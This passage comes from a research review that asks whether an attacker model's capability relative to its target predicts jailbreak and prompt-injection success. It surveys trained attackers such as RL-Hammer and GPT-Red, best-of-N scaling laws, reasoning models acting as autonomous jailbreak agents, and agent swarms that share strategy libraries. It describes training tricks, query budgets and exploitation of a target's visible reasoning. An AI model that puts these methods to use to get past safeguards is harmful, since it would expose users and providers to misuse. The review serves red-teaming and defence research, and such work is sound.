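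Some recent, capable models are still easy to break, which is a more direct challenge to using the exam score as a stand-in. Xu and colleagues report average success rates across their 13 attacks of 61.8% against Qwen3-235B and 61.6% against DeepSeek-V3. The rate was 61.9% against Mistral 7B, a far smaller model from 2023, and only 41.6% against Llama 3 8B. Two closed models were much harder to break, with rates of 16.8% for OpenAI's o1-mini and 23.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Xu and colleagues describe a leap in robustness among recent models and suggest that it comes from newer training methods, such as teaching a model to reason about safety rules before it answers. The results for Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3 show that not all recent models are more robust.

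Comparing models from one company removes some of the differences between developers. *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026) tested one attack on ten OpenAI models, using 1,699 probes in total. The attack never succeeded against the smallest model, gpt-5-mini, but sometimes succeeded against gpt-5.4, the largest standard model. The paper concludes that training methods determine robustness. The evidence for this is limited, because the attack succeeded against gpt-5.4 only 1.7% of the time, which would be about three successes if the probes were spread evenly. Among the models the attack broke, its success rate fell from about 15% for GPT-4.1 to 4.2% for GPT-5.1 and 1.7% for gpt-5.4. Newer models are usually both more capable and better trained, so capability or training could explain this decline.

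Anthropic's models give a better example of robustness declining from one version to the next. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models*, Fable 5 produced 620 confirmed harmful answers. Its successor, Fable 5.1, produced 1,282, although it faced only half as many families of attack. Fable 5.1 is unlikely to be much less capable than Fable 5, so the difference probably lies in the safeguards.

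The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), the widest survey of frontier models, also finds little connection between capability and robustness. Models' scores on GPQA, a difficult science exam, accounted for about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attacks from a public competition (R-squared 0.097). The institute attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to the effort and resources that companies put into them.

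The institute's own testing also includes a comparison in which capability is fixed. Its experts needed far longer to find a jailbreak for biological misuse than for other kinds of request on the same model. The model's exam score is the same in both cases, so the difference must come from how the company protected each subject. However, some of that protection comes from separate monitoring systems, which the 600-pair study was not designed to measure.

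### Capability still tracks resistance on average

Panfilov and colleagues can point out that only four of their 29 targets were clear exceptions to the trend, and that the Qwen2.5 curve also held for closed models. Neither result would be likely if safety training varied independently of capability.

Newer support also comes from comparisons within model families. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (Pal, 2026) tested twelve models on 400 harmful requests, first plain and then wrapped in published jailbreak templates. With the templates, success fell from 70.8% against the 0.5B Qwen2.5 model to 51.2% against the 7B and 12.6% against the 72B, and from 65.6% against the 1B Llama model to 53.8% against the 3B and 17.4% against the 70B. The attack was the same throughout, so this resembles a fixed attacker facing increasingly capable targets.

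Mixtral, an apparent exception in the study, supports the use of exam scores. It has 47 billion parameters but complied with 41% of the wrapped requests, far more than the 70B models did. Its exam score in the 600-pair study is only 0.42, close to that of much smaller models, and it resisted about as well as that score would suggest. Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, is harder to explain. It complied with 25.4% of the wrapped requests, less than half the rate of Llama 3.2 3B, which is about the same size.

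Pal cautions that the small models ran locally in compressed form while the large ones ran on commercial services, and that either difference might affect how often a model refuses. The automatic judge also agreed less with a human checker on the models that complied most often. Earlier work on size is mixed. According to Pal's review, HarmBench found no link between size and robustness within families, and in one family distilled from DeepSeek's models, attacks that search for strings of characters worked better on the larger versions.

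Pal's Llama results seem to contradict the calculation for Llama 3.1, in which the 70B model was the easier target, but the two tests measure different things. Pal sent each request once in an existing template, whereas the attackers in the 600-pair study could revise their prompts over about 25 attempts. A more capable model may be better at recognising a familiar trick without being better at resisting an attacker that adapts to its refusals. Nobody seems to have tested this by running both kinds of attack on the same models.

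The range of models tested also affects how strong the link looks. The 600-pair study included targets that barely beat guessing on the exam and some of the strongest models of early 2025. Over so wide a range, the effect of capability will be visible despite differences in training. The UK AI Security Institute looked only at frontier models, which are closer together in capability, so differences in training should account for more of the variation. The R-squared values of 0.83 in the first study and 0.097 in the second may therefore both be right, although the attacks differed as well.

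A company choosing between leading models will usually be comparing models with similar exam scores, so the capability gap is little help in judging which is safer. It would do better to attack each model with a few modest attackers, estimate b from the results, and use the slope to predict how a stronger attacker would do. The exam score alone isn't enough to estimate b, and the same hypothetical attacker's predicted success rate can be 41% or 92% against targets of almost equal capability, depending on b.

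## The case that the attacker's specialised training and effort matter more

The 600-pair study compared attackers that had never practised attacking and gave each about 25 tries per goal. With practice and effort held constant, general capability was the main thing that varied, so it isn't surprising that exam scores tracked success so well. Real attackers differ widely in both, and the study can't show how much either would matter.

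On the rival view, an exam score misses most of what makes an attacker strong. A small model that has spent days learning what works on one target may do better than a far more capable model attacking that target for the first time, and an attacker with thousands of tries may do better than one with 25. Panfilov and colleagues concede the point about training. They write that their framework may miss the improvement if someone can train a weak model into a much stronger attacker, because it uses the exam score as a fixed measure of attacking ability.

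### How a model learns to attack

Most of the trained attackers learn by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries something, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat well-rewarded behaviour. The method suits attackers because the trainer needs only the target's responses, so anyone who can send a commercial model enough queries can train an attacker against it without seeing its weights.

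RL-Hammer, a method from Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, is a simple example. It trains prompt injections against AI agents, as follows:

1. The attacker receives a goal, such as getting an assistant to unlock its user's front door, and writes eight versions of an injection.
2. The target reads each version in the output of a tool it is using.
3. A short program checks whether the target took the action. A version that worked earns 1 and the others earn 0.
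4. The algorithm scores each version against the rest of its group and adjusts the attacker so that it writes more like the better ones.

The score in the last step is (reward − group average) / group standard deviation. If two of the eight versions work, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the two successes score about +1.7 and the six failures about −0.6. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the attacker learns nothing. This is the main obstacle to training against a well-defended target. When Wen and colleagues trained directly against such models, success stayed near zero however long they trained.

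They got round this by training against both the hard target and an easier one, giving the attacker partial credit for beating only one of them. The attacker soon makes progress on the easy target, and sometimes one of its tactics also works on the hard one, which gives the algorithm a success there to reward.

With 310 training goals, eight versions of each and 40 passes through the list, the attacker writes about 99,000 injections before its final test. A budget of 25 attempts includes none of these. Wen and colleagues call the cost of these queries a limitation and note that a provider might notice and ban the account. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues describe their own trained attackers as "amortized", meaning that the intensive search happens once, during training, rather than again for every goal.

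### Small attackers against larger targets

RL-Hammer's attacker starts as Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 0.41 on MMLU-Pro in the 600-pair study. Wen and colleagues tested it on 100 goals that it had not seen in training, before and after practice on each target:

| Target | Untrained attacker | Attacker trained on this target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 98% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0% | 92% |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 72% |
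| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1% | 92% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3% | 83% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0% | 77% |

A rise in general capability can't explain the jump. The training rewards only successful attacks, and Wen and colleagues removed the part of the algorithm that would have kept the model close to its original behaviour, so its exam score, if anything, probably fell.

These are prompt injections, whereas the 600-pair curve describes jailbreaks. But the same method also worked for jailbreaking, with success rates of 99% against GPT-4o and 97% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet on AdvBench, another standard list of harmful requests. Jailbreak-R1, an earlier attacker also trained by reinforcement learning, reached 47% and 3% on the same list, even with ten tries per goal. So training alone is not enough, and how it is done matters a great deal.

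The advantage shrinks in more realistic conditions. In the test reported in the table, the target had only two tools, the one its user needed and the one the attacker wanted it to misuse. On AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives the agent all the tools in its environment, RL-Hammer succeeded 51% of the time against GPT-4o and 26% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 21% and 12% for the best handwritten attack. The targets completed the attacker's tasks only 63% and 40% of the time when the user asked for them directly, so no attack could have scored much higher.

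Other small attackers have done well. In *SIRAJ*, Zhou, Elgohary and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter attacker that broke AI agents more often than the 671-billion-parameter general-purpose reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 did. The 1.5-billion-parameter attacker in *Learning to Inject* (2026) succeeded on AgentDojo against GPT-5 Nano, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

It is less clear that these small models have become good at attacking in general. Wen and colleagues found that a trained attacker usually settles on one pattern, which it wraps around every goal, and that someone could reuse the pattern without running the attacker. Different training runs settled on different patterns. When the team added a reward for variety, the attackers learned to change capital letters or add irrelevant questions but kept the same underlying trick. Such an attacker has learned something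 closer to a trick that works on one target than to a general skill, which would explain why its general capability matters so little when it attacks.

### GPT-Red

OpenAI's GPT-Red, announced in July 2026, applies the same idea to a much more capable model. OpenAI trained it to find prompt injections and uses it to test models before release and to produce attacks for training the next ones. Its training took roughly as much computing power as the reinforcement-learning stage of OpenAI's recent production models, according to *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI keeps the model for internal use.

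GPT-Red learns by self-play, in which attacker and defender train at the same time and each improves against the other. (Wallace and colleagues call the target the defender.) In each round:

1. The system picks a task, such as a web search or a coding job, and a defender to carry it out.
2. It chooses one place where an outsider could plausibly plant text, such as an email or a search result, and gives the attacker a goal.
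3. The attacker drafts an injection, tries it on the defender, studies the response and revises. When it is satisfied, it submits a final version.
4. Automatic checks reject any attack that breaks the rules, for example by changing something a real outsider could not touch. A rejected attack earns nothing.
5. The defender meets the final version in the middle of its task. The attacker earns a reward if the injection works, and the defender earns one for resisting it and finishing the original task.

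The last condition stops a defender from winning by refusing to do anything. As the defender learns to resist one kind of attack, the attacker's success drops until it finds a new one. Wallace and colleagues saw this cycle repeat throughout training.

Attackers trained against a single defender often settled on one narrow type of attack, much as RL-Hammer does, so the team trained GPT-Red against many. When they trained an early version against nine defenders and replayed each successful attack on the other eight, the attacks did not always work, which suggests that the attacker was looking for each model's weaknesses separately. When the team trained the attacker against a fixed defender, the attacker became good at beating that defender but worse against others.

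GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, so comparing the two shows how much practice adds when general capability is about the same. The comparison does not show that practice can overcome a lack of general capability. The team's smaller self-play experiments do not show this either, because the attacker started out larger than the defender.

The main comparison between GPT-Red and human testers targeted GPT-5.1, using scenarios from a public competition in which people had tried to inject prompts into AI agents. None of the scenarios had appeared in GPT-Red's training. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that human testers succeeded in 13% of the scenarios and GPT-Red in 84%. Wallace and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5 as an attacker. It did about as well as the humans when it had to write an attack without trying it on the target, and much better when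 it could query the target and revise, though not as well as GPT-Red.

Search alone took the same model, with the same exam score, from human level to far above it, and training then added more. GPT-Red tended to make more queries than GPT-5.5, but it also beat GPT-5.5 at the same number of queries, so part of its lead comes from using them better.

The gap between 13% and 84% reflects more than the difference between human and machine skill. GPT-Red could test drafts on a copy of the target before submitting, and it sometimes saw the target's full reasoning and word probabilities, which few outsiders would get. GPT-5.1 was also an easy target, because OpenAI had not yet started training its models on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red doesn't consider.

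A second test compared GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 without human participants. Each tried to steal data from a coding agent built on GPT-5.4 mini in ten scenarios, using the same tools, with three runs apiece. They did about equally well on the easier scenarios, but GPT-Red went on to solve harder ones after GPT-5.5 stopped making progress. If this holds more widely, tests with easy goals will understate the benefit of specialised training.

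GPT-Red found working attacks against every earlier GPT-5 model through GPT-5.5. When the team replayed a set of its attacks against older versions, the attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often on the earliest version as on later ones. This trend fits the capability-gap explanation, although the newer models had also had more training against injections.

GPT-5.6, which OpenAI trained on GPT-Red's attacks, was far harder to break. Attacks in which the planted text imitates the target's own reasoning worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. In the competition scenarios, fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attempts on GPT-5.6 succeeded, though this can't be compared directly with the 84% for GPT-5.1, which is the share of scenarios broken. GPT-5.6 is probably not far enough ahead of GPT-5.5 in general capability to explain the drop, so training against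 this attacker is the likelier cause. The training also helped with scenarios and types of attack that the team had held back from it, where GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the time.

GPT-Red has had less practice on jailbreaks than on injections, so these results provide little direct evidence about the jailbreak curve. But they show that two attackers with nearly the same general capability can differ greatly in strength.

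### What more attempts buy

Retrying is the simplest form of effort, and researchers have studied it most carefully for best-of-N attacks. The attacker sends many randomly altered versions of a refused prompt and succeeds if any one of them works. Unlike PAIR or GPT-Red's search, a best-of-N attack doesn't use the results of earlier attempts.

In *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) derive how attack success should grow with repeated tries. If p is the chance that the target answers safely on one try at a given goal, the failure rate after k independent tries is the average of p^k over all goals. Nearly all the remaining failures soon come from the hardest goals, so how fast success grows depends on how hard those goals are.

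If some goals are almost perfectly safe, with p arbitrarily close to 1, the attacker's failure rate shrinks slowly, in proportion to k^(−ν), where ν depends on how common such goals are. With ν = 0.5, an attacker needs 100 times as many tries to cut the failure rate to a tenth. If even the safest goal has some minimum chance of breaking on each try, the failure rate is also multiplied by e^(−μk), where μ reflects that minimum, so it falls exponentially.

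Halder and colleagues found both patterns in practice. Attack success grew slowly when the prompt had no adversarial string attached. Adding one made success grow much faster against Llama 3.2 3B, but it still grew slowly against GPT-Turbo-4.5, the stronger model.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes both halves of this picture. In Biroli's analysis, the exponent ν rises slowly with the number of tries instead of staying constant. The switch to exponential growth may also be an artefact of short lists of test goals. Any finite list has a hardest goal, and once that goal is the only one unbroken, failures must fall exponentially, even if they would not have done so on a longer list. Biroli instead describes each target with five numbers, mainly the average difficulty of its goals and how much the difficulty varies. Fitted to data from 100 tries or fewer, this model predicted success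 rates at 10,000 tries.

Independent tries also use queries inefficiently. Wallace and colleagues gave an untrained attacker the same number of queries either as separate tries or as a sequence in which it could revise after each response. The sequence worked better, and its advantage grew with the number of queries. Adaptive attackers also did better in *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models*, where fixed disguises almost never worked on the two models and adaptive search accounted for most of the successful attacks.

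### What this does to a curve fitted at 25 tries

The curve in the 600-pair study gives the success rate after about 25 tries, and attackers with other budgets need a different curve. The size of the difference depends on how much the goals vary in difficulty. Suppose an attacker breaks 20% of goals with 25 tries and then gets 250. If all the goals were equally hard, its success rate would rise to 89%. If the negative logarithm of the success rate instead fell as a power law, k^(−0.3), where k is the number of tries, the success rate would rise only to 45%.

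The median slope in the 600-pair study is 1.73, so that smaller gain, from 20% to 45%, is worth about 0.68 on the log-odds scale of the exam. An attacker that scores 0.50 would have to score 0.66 to match it without extra tries, or 0.88 if the goals were equally hard. Both scores are illustrations that rest on an assumed exponent, but even the lower one suggests that ten times the effort can be worth roughly a generation of progress in models.

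Extra tries may not raise the log-odds of success equally against every target. Halder and colleagues found that repeated tries raised success faster against the weaker model. If that is typical, allowing more tries would make the curve steeper and the gap look more important. If the increase were equal, the curve would only shift, and the gap would predict success just as well.

Targets can also change places. The table shows success rates calculated from Biroli's published values for two small models under a best-of-N attack that adds random noise to the prompt's internal representation:

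| Tries per goal | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 22% | about 5% |
| 25 | about 68% | about 68% |
| 100 | about 86% | about 97% |

With one try, the Llama model looks four times as easy to break. At 25 tries the two are level, and at 100 the Qwen model is easier to break. The comparison changes because the Llama model's goals vary much more in difficulty, so some succeed immediately while others take many tries. Biroli tuned the strength of the noise separately for each model, so the table doesn't rank their overall safety, but it does show that a comparison made at 25 tries need not hold at other numbers of tries. Biroli's model also covers only independent tries, and the tries in PAIR and TAP are not independent, so it can't be used to convert the 600-pair results directly.

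Some testers measure the effort needed to break a model instead of giving attackers a fixed budget. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reports that the UK AI Security Institute has broken every system it has tested, but that the time its experts needed rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models within six months. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, and found that it varied more than a hundredfold. None of FAR.AI's attacks broke Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and it estimated that a general-purpose jailbreak of either would cost at least $14,000. In a test limited to 25 tries per goal, attacks on both models might well have had a success rate close to zero, but so might attacks on a model that could be broken for a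 few hundred dollars.

### Trained attackers often fail on new targets

Panfilov and colleagues mainly reply that attackers trained on one target often do poorly against newer ones. The RL-Hammer results largely support this. The attacker that broke GPT-4o 98% of the time succeeded 56% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 38% against Claude 4 Sonnet, but only 7% against GPT-5-mini, 1% against GPT-5 and 0% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An attacker trained on GPT-5-mini never succeeded against the larger GPT-5.

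Transfer works better in the other direction. The attacker trained on GPT-5 succeeded 63% of the time against GPT-4o and 80% against GPT-4o-mini. Transfer can also work very well between closely related models. An attacker trained on the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign, a model that Meta hardened against injections, succeeded 99% of the time against the 70-billion-parameter version. So size isn't the barrier, and neither is age alone, since attackers trained on other companies' commercial models did badly against Claude 3.5 Sonnet whichever one they had trained on.

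Poor transfer is a strong reply when the attacker is an outsider with limited access to a new model. But an attacker who can query the new model enough can train again, as *Heads of Security* (2026) did when it trained fresh RL-Hammer attackers against GPT-5.6-Luna and the open model GPT-OSS-20B. Poor transfer then makes an attack take more work but doesn't rule it out.

GPT-Red also transfers much better than the small attackers. It beat GPT-5.5 at attacking agents in scenarios it had never practised. OpenAI also tested it against an AI agent that ran a vending machine in the company's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red achieved all three of its goals on the real system, including cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents. The variety of defenders in its training probably helps, and its greater general capability may too. These explanations are hard to separate because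 nobody seems to have given a small model the same training.

### Capability may decide how much training helps

The gap claim compares attackers that use the same method, and specialised training can be seen as another method. Training may then shift the curve relating success to the capability gap, as a better search procedure does, only further. On this reading, RL-Hammer's success doesn't contradict the claim, because it doesn't show a weak model beating a more capable one that had the same training.

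OpenAI, by contrast, expects the automated attacker it trained to test Atlas, its web-browsing agent, to improve as the underlying models do, because it draws on their reasoning and planning. That is plausible for an attacker that plans and revises, as GPT-Red does, but less obvious for RL-Hammer, whose final product is a fixed pattern.

Capable models can also improve the attack methods themselves. In *Claudini*, researchers gave coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex more than 30 published attack algorithms and a way to test new ones. The agents' best algorithm broke GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open safety model, on up to 80% of a set of dangerous requests, while existing methods stayed below 50%. These algorithms need the target's weights, so they are a different kind of attack from PAIR or RL-Hammer. But if general capability produces better search and training, then some of the success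 that seems to come from effort comes indirectly from capability.

Training on more goals does not always help, either. In *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025), which trains attackers to hold whole conversations, increasing the number of training goals from 100 to 200 raised success from 46% to 71.5% in one test, but increasing it to 1,200 lowered success to 65%. Training budgets also affect comparisons between methods. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for defences against prompt injection, gave RL-Hammer and another trained attacker their full published training schedules instead of a smaller matched budget. Both improved against nearly every defence, but AutoDojo's own attack was still the strongest against eight of them.

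To settle the matter, researchers could take attackers across the range of exam scores, give each the same number of training queries against the same targets, and fit the curve again. If the capable models still came out ahead by a similar margin, training would only shift the curve, and the gap would remain a useful predictor. If the small models caught up, the exam score would predict success only for untrained attackers. The conversation study is a small step in this direction, since its method still beat rival attacks when the researchers used attackers of other designs and sizes. But that shows only that training helps many kinds of model, not whether it helps the capable ones more.

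## Do stronger attackers still do better among recent models?

The 600-pair study by Panfilov and colleagues did not test frontier models against each other because it had no attackers that strong. Several later experiments used much stronger attackers, and the more capable ones still generally did better. The results for targets are less consistent, and one strong model was a very poor attacker.

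### Four reasoning models against nine targets

In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) used four attackers that reason privately before answering: DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B. They first posted the study in August 2025, and *Nature Communications* published it in February 2026. Each attacker received one set of instructions, with a goal, suggested persuasion tactics and advice on handling refusals, and then talked to the target for ten turns without further help.

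The study used nine targets and 70 harmful goals. Three judge models scored every reply from 0 to 5, and a goal counted as broken only if some reply earned a 5, meaning instructions detailed enough for a layperson to follow. This standard is stricter than HarmBench's. When given the goals directly, even the most compliant target, DeepSeek-V3, earned a 5 on only three of the 70.

The headline success rate is 97%, which is easy to misread. It means that on 68 of the 70 goals, at least one of the four attackers got a top-scoring reply from at least one of the nine targets. Each goal therefore had 36 conversations in which to fail. If every conversation had an independent 10% chance of success, the pooled figure would be about 98%. The attackers' separate results differ enormously:

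| Attacker | Goals broken on at least one target | Average harm score | Refusals it met |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90% | 1.85 | 1,236 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 87% | 2.19 | 1,014 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% | 1.70 | 801 |
| Qwen3 235B | 13% | 0.55 | 2,003 |

These figures combine results from nine targets, some of them very weak. Claude 4 Sonnet gave a top-scoring reply on two of the 70 goals (about 3%) with all four attackers combined. So DeepSeek-R1, despite its 90% overall, cannot have succeeded against Claude on more than two goals.

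### Why Qwen3 235B failed

Qwen3 235B failed for reasons that an academic exam would not detect. Its instructions were to hide its strategy, but it often listed the questions it planned to ask or explained its approach in its messages, so the targets could anticipate the attack. It also confused its role and would try to prevent a jailbreak instead of carrying one out, which steered the conversation back to safe topics.

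All four attackers were strong reasoning models from the first half of 2025, and differences in their general capability could not plausibly explain the gap between 90% and 13%. Qwen3 235B is a clear counter-example to the claim that a higher exam score makes a better attacker.

Qwen3 235B's poor showing is weaker evidence against the claim that Panfilov and colleagues tested, because they removed their attackers' refusals first. Its slips into the defender's role look like a product of safety training, and unlocking the model might well have prevented them. Revealing its plan to the target is a different kind of failure, closer to the trouble Chao and colleagues had getting GPT-3.5 to keep to an output format. A method that sends the target only a finished prompt would keep most of the plan out of the target's view. So Qwen3 235B may have had the ability to attack but lacked the setup to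 use it. If so, the exam score is a better guide to how good an attacker a model could become than to how good it is when first given the job.

The other three attackers had milder versions of the same problem. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes recognised that it had succeeded and then refused to go on, citing ethical concerns. Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to thank the target and stop. Grok 3 Mini kept pressing for more detail, which is why it has the highest average harm score even though DeepSeek-R1 achieved slightly more goals. Which attacker ranks first therefore depends partly on whether the measure is goals achieved or the amount of harmful material extracted.

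Hagendorff and colleagues also tried DeepSeek-V3 as an attacker, choosing it because it seldom refuses. It shares a base model with DeepSeek-R1 but does not reason before answering. On ten randomly chosen goals, it got four top-scoring replies out of 900, or 0.4%. In the main experiment, the average share was between 2.3% and 7.9%, depending on the type of goal, and that average includes Qwen3 235B. The team concludes that reasoning is essential. One model on ten goals is weak evidence for that, but the result is consistent with the claim that more capable attackers do better.

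The instructions mattered too. Most of the tactics the attackers used came from them, and attackers given only a brief order to jailbreak the target seemed unable to succeed.

### The targets in that study do not line up by capability

These are the shares of goals on which a target gave a top-scoring reply to at least one of the four attackers:

| Target | Goals broken |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90% |
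| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% |
| Qwen3 30B | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 61% |
| o4-mini | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 33% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 3% |

Llama 3.1 70B resisted attacks as well as o4-mini, a newer reasoning model, and far better than DeepSeek-V3, which is more capable than Llama by most measures. The 600-pair study's curve for Llama 3.1 70B predicts much less resistance. According to a new calculation from the published values, an attacker scoring 0.80 on the exam, roughly the level of reasoning models of that period, should succeed on about 96% of goals. Four such attackers together succeeded on 33%. The stricter bar for success must account for some of that difference, and each attacker had one conversation per goal instead of about 25 tries. So the mismatch alone doesn't refute the curve, but the ordering of the targets is hard to reconcile with it, because every target faced the same attackers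 under the same rules.

Weak attackers can't explain Claude 4 Sonnet's resistance, though they could explain that of the closed models in the 600-pair study. The attackers here were from roughly the same generation as Claude, and they still had little success.

### Teams of agents attack seven models

The best recent test of the gap claim is Google DeepMind's *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande et al., November 2026). It tested four attackers against seven targets, with the same method and budget throughout.

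They built 100 scenarios in which an AI agent uses tools to carry out a task for its user, and the attacker can plant text in the last tool result. The attacker wins if the agent then makes a specific tool call unrelated to the user's request, with exactly the right tool and almost exactly the right inputs. In one example, the user wants to book a tutoring session and the planted text gets the agent to log someone's blood pressure and heart rate.

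The planted goals are deliberately harmless. A model might refuse to steal passwords because it recognises theft, even if it is bad at telling its user's instructions from a stranger's. With harmless goals, the test mainly measures whether the model can make this distinction, but success rates will probably be higher than they would be for an attacker with a plainly malicious goal.

For each scenario, 16 copies of the attacking model worked in eight pairs, and each pair started with a different strategy. The copies tested drafts on the target, received the scores, posted notes on a shared board and looked up the best drafts found so far. Each copy got 20 tries, for a total of 320 queries per scenario, though most of the comparisons count only the first 150. The attackers had no access to the target's reasoning, and Google's models ran without the filters that normally surround them.

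The table shows attack success rates, calculated from Kurakin and colleagues' figures for how often targets resisted. Its columns list the attackers from least to most capable.

| Target | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini 4 Argon | Argon, 320 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 87% | 89% | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 18% | 30% | 69% | 94% |
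| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 23% | 27% | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13% | 34% |
| Kimi K3 | 91% | 91% | 93% | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 92% | 93% | 93% | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash | 94% | 93% | 97% | 99% | 99% |
| Average | 58% | 58% | 61% | 77% | 88% |

Argon is the best attacker against every target. Against Gemini 3.7 Flash, success rises from 21% with the oldest attacker to 69% with Argon. At least for prompt injection, these results fill in the region missing from the 600-pair grid, where well-defended models face an attacker more capable than themselves. These models were much easier to break, as the gap claim predicts.

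The improvement also fits an S-shaped curve. On the log-odds scale, replacing Gemini 3.6 Flash with Argon as the attacker adds between 1.8 and 2.2 against five of the six targets for which the step is defined. The exception is Kimi K3, where it adds 0.6, but that estimate rests on nine failures with one attacker and five with the other. In percentage points, the gains are much less even, at 14 points against Gemini 3.6 Flash and 48 against Gemini 3.7 Flash, because the same log-odds step changes the success rate most when that rate is near 50%.

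The results with Argon as the target roughly fit too. Subtracting two units of log-odds from Argon's 13% success rate against itself predicts about 2% for the oldest attacker. It succeeded in 0 of 100 scenarios, a difference well within chance. None of the three Flash attackers succeeded at all, which may hint that success drops faster than predicted when the target is far ahead, but 100 scenarios are too few to distinguish 0% from 2% with any confidence.

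### Where the DeepMind grid does not fit

In the DeepMind grid, the success rate of models attacking copies of themselves is 83% for Gemini 3.6 Flash, 18% for 3.7 Flash, 27% for 3.8 Flash and 13% for Argon. The capability gap is zero in all four cases, so these rates would be the same if the gap alone determined success.

The step from Gemini 3.6 Flash to 3.7 Flash is the hardest to explain by general capability. Both models average 58% success as attackers, but the same attacker that broke 3.6 Flash in 83% of scenarios broke 3.7 Flash in only 21%. That is a drop of 2.9 in log-odds, larger than the difference between the weakest and strongest attackers in the grid. A gain in general capability large enough to cause that drop would also have made 3.7 Flash a better attacker. The obvious explanation is a change in how Google trained the newer model to handle planted instructions.

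The three open-weight targets, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash, fit even worse. Kurakin and colleagues point out that all three do well on standard capability tests, yet every attacker, including the oldest Flash model, broke each of them in more than 90% of scenarios. A curve fitted to the Gemini models would predict these results badly.

The grid supports the general idea that stronger attackers gain a roughly constant amount in log-odds, but its attacks are prompt injections, so we can't use it to estimate the slope or intercept for jailbreaks.

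### Queries, notes and a look at the target's reasoning

Argon's success also depended heavily on its query budget. Going from 150 to 320 queries raised its success rate against itself from 13% to 34%, and against Gemini 3.7 Flash from 69% to 94%. The second gain is 1.9 in log-odds, slightly more than the 1.6 gained by replacing Gemini 3.8 Flash with Argon, a much better model, at 150 queries. None of these attackers had special training, unlike Wallace and colleagues' GPT-Red.

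Kurakin and colleagues also tested a library of past strategies. Each entry describes an approach and gives examples that worked. They filled the library in advance by attacking an older version of Gemini many times, and gave each pair of agents one strategy to start from. All the runs in this comparison targeted Gemini 3.8 Flash. The published figures are labelled only by model name, but they match the main grid if the names refer to attackers, so the table reads them that way:

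| Library | Gemini 3.8 Flash as attacker | Argon as attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Empty throughout | 9% | 65% |
| Filled beforehand, then fixed | 27% | 66% |
| Empty at first, updated after each success | 39% | 95% |

The ready-made library tripled the weaker attacker's success but did not improve Argon's, presumably because Argon found the same tricks unaided. The main grid used the library, so it understates the gap between the two attackers when they work alone. That gap is 2.9 in log-odds without the library and 1.7 when they use it.

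Both attackers did much better when the library could grow during the test. Argon's success rate rose from 65% to 95% as it applied lessons from earlier scenarios to later ones. The 600-pair study started every goal from scratch, which suits a clean comparison but doesn't resemble someone who attacks the same system day after day. That person's success rate could be much higher on the hundredth goal than on the first, and a curve fitted to independent goals would miss the improvement.

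Information about the target can also partly make up for an attacker's lower capability. When Gemini 3.8 Flash could read the target's reasoning, its success rate rose from 0% to 8% against Argon and from 27% to 39% against a copy of itself. Hiding a model's reasoning from users therefore gives some protection against these attacks.

The grid tests bare models, and products are harder to attack. In a separate test on 80 scenarios from the AgentDojo benchmark, GLM-5.3 attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash through Google's public service, with all its outside defences switched on. The team's method succeeded in six of the 80 scenarios within 25 queries, and an existing open-source attack succeeded in two. These results aren't directly comparable with the 80–90% figures for the same target, because the budget was smaller and the goals were malicious, but they are much lower.

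### A small attacker with better notes

The attack method can matter more than the choice between a small attacker and a large one. *Reject, Remember, Retry* (Novikova, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two Mistral models as attackers, Mistral Small and Mistral Large, both from February 2024. Each used four conversational methods against six targets, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two Llama 3 models. Each run had at most 20 queries, and a goal counted as broken if any of five runs succeeded.

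Three of the four methods, including Crescendo, already existed, and the paper introduces the fourth. Like Crescendo, the new method deletes failed turns from the conversation so the target no longer sees them, but the attacker keeps a short running note of what it tried, why it failed and what remains open.

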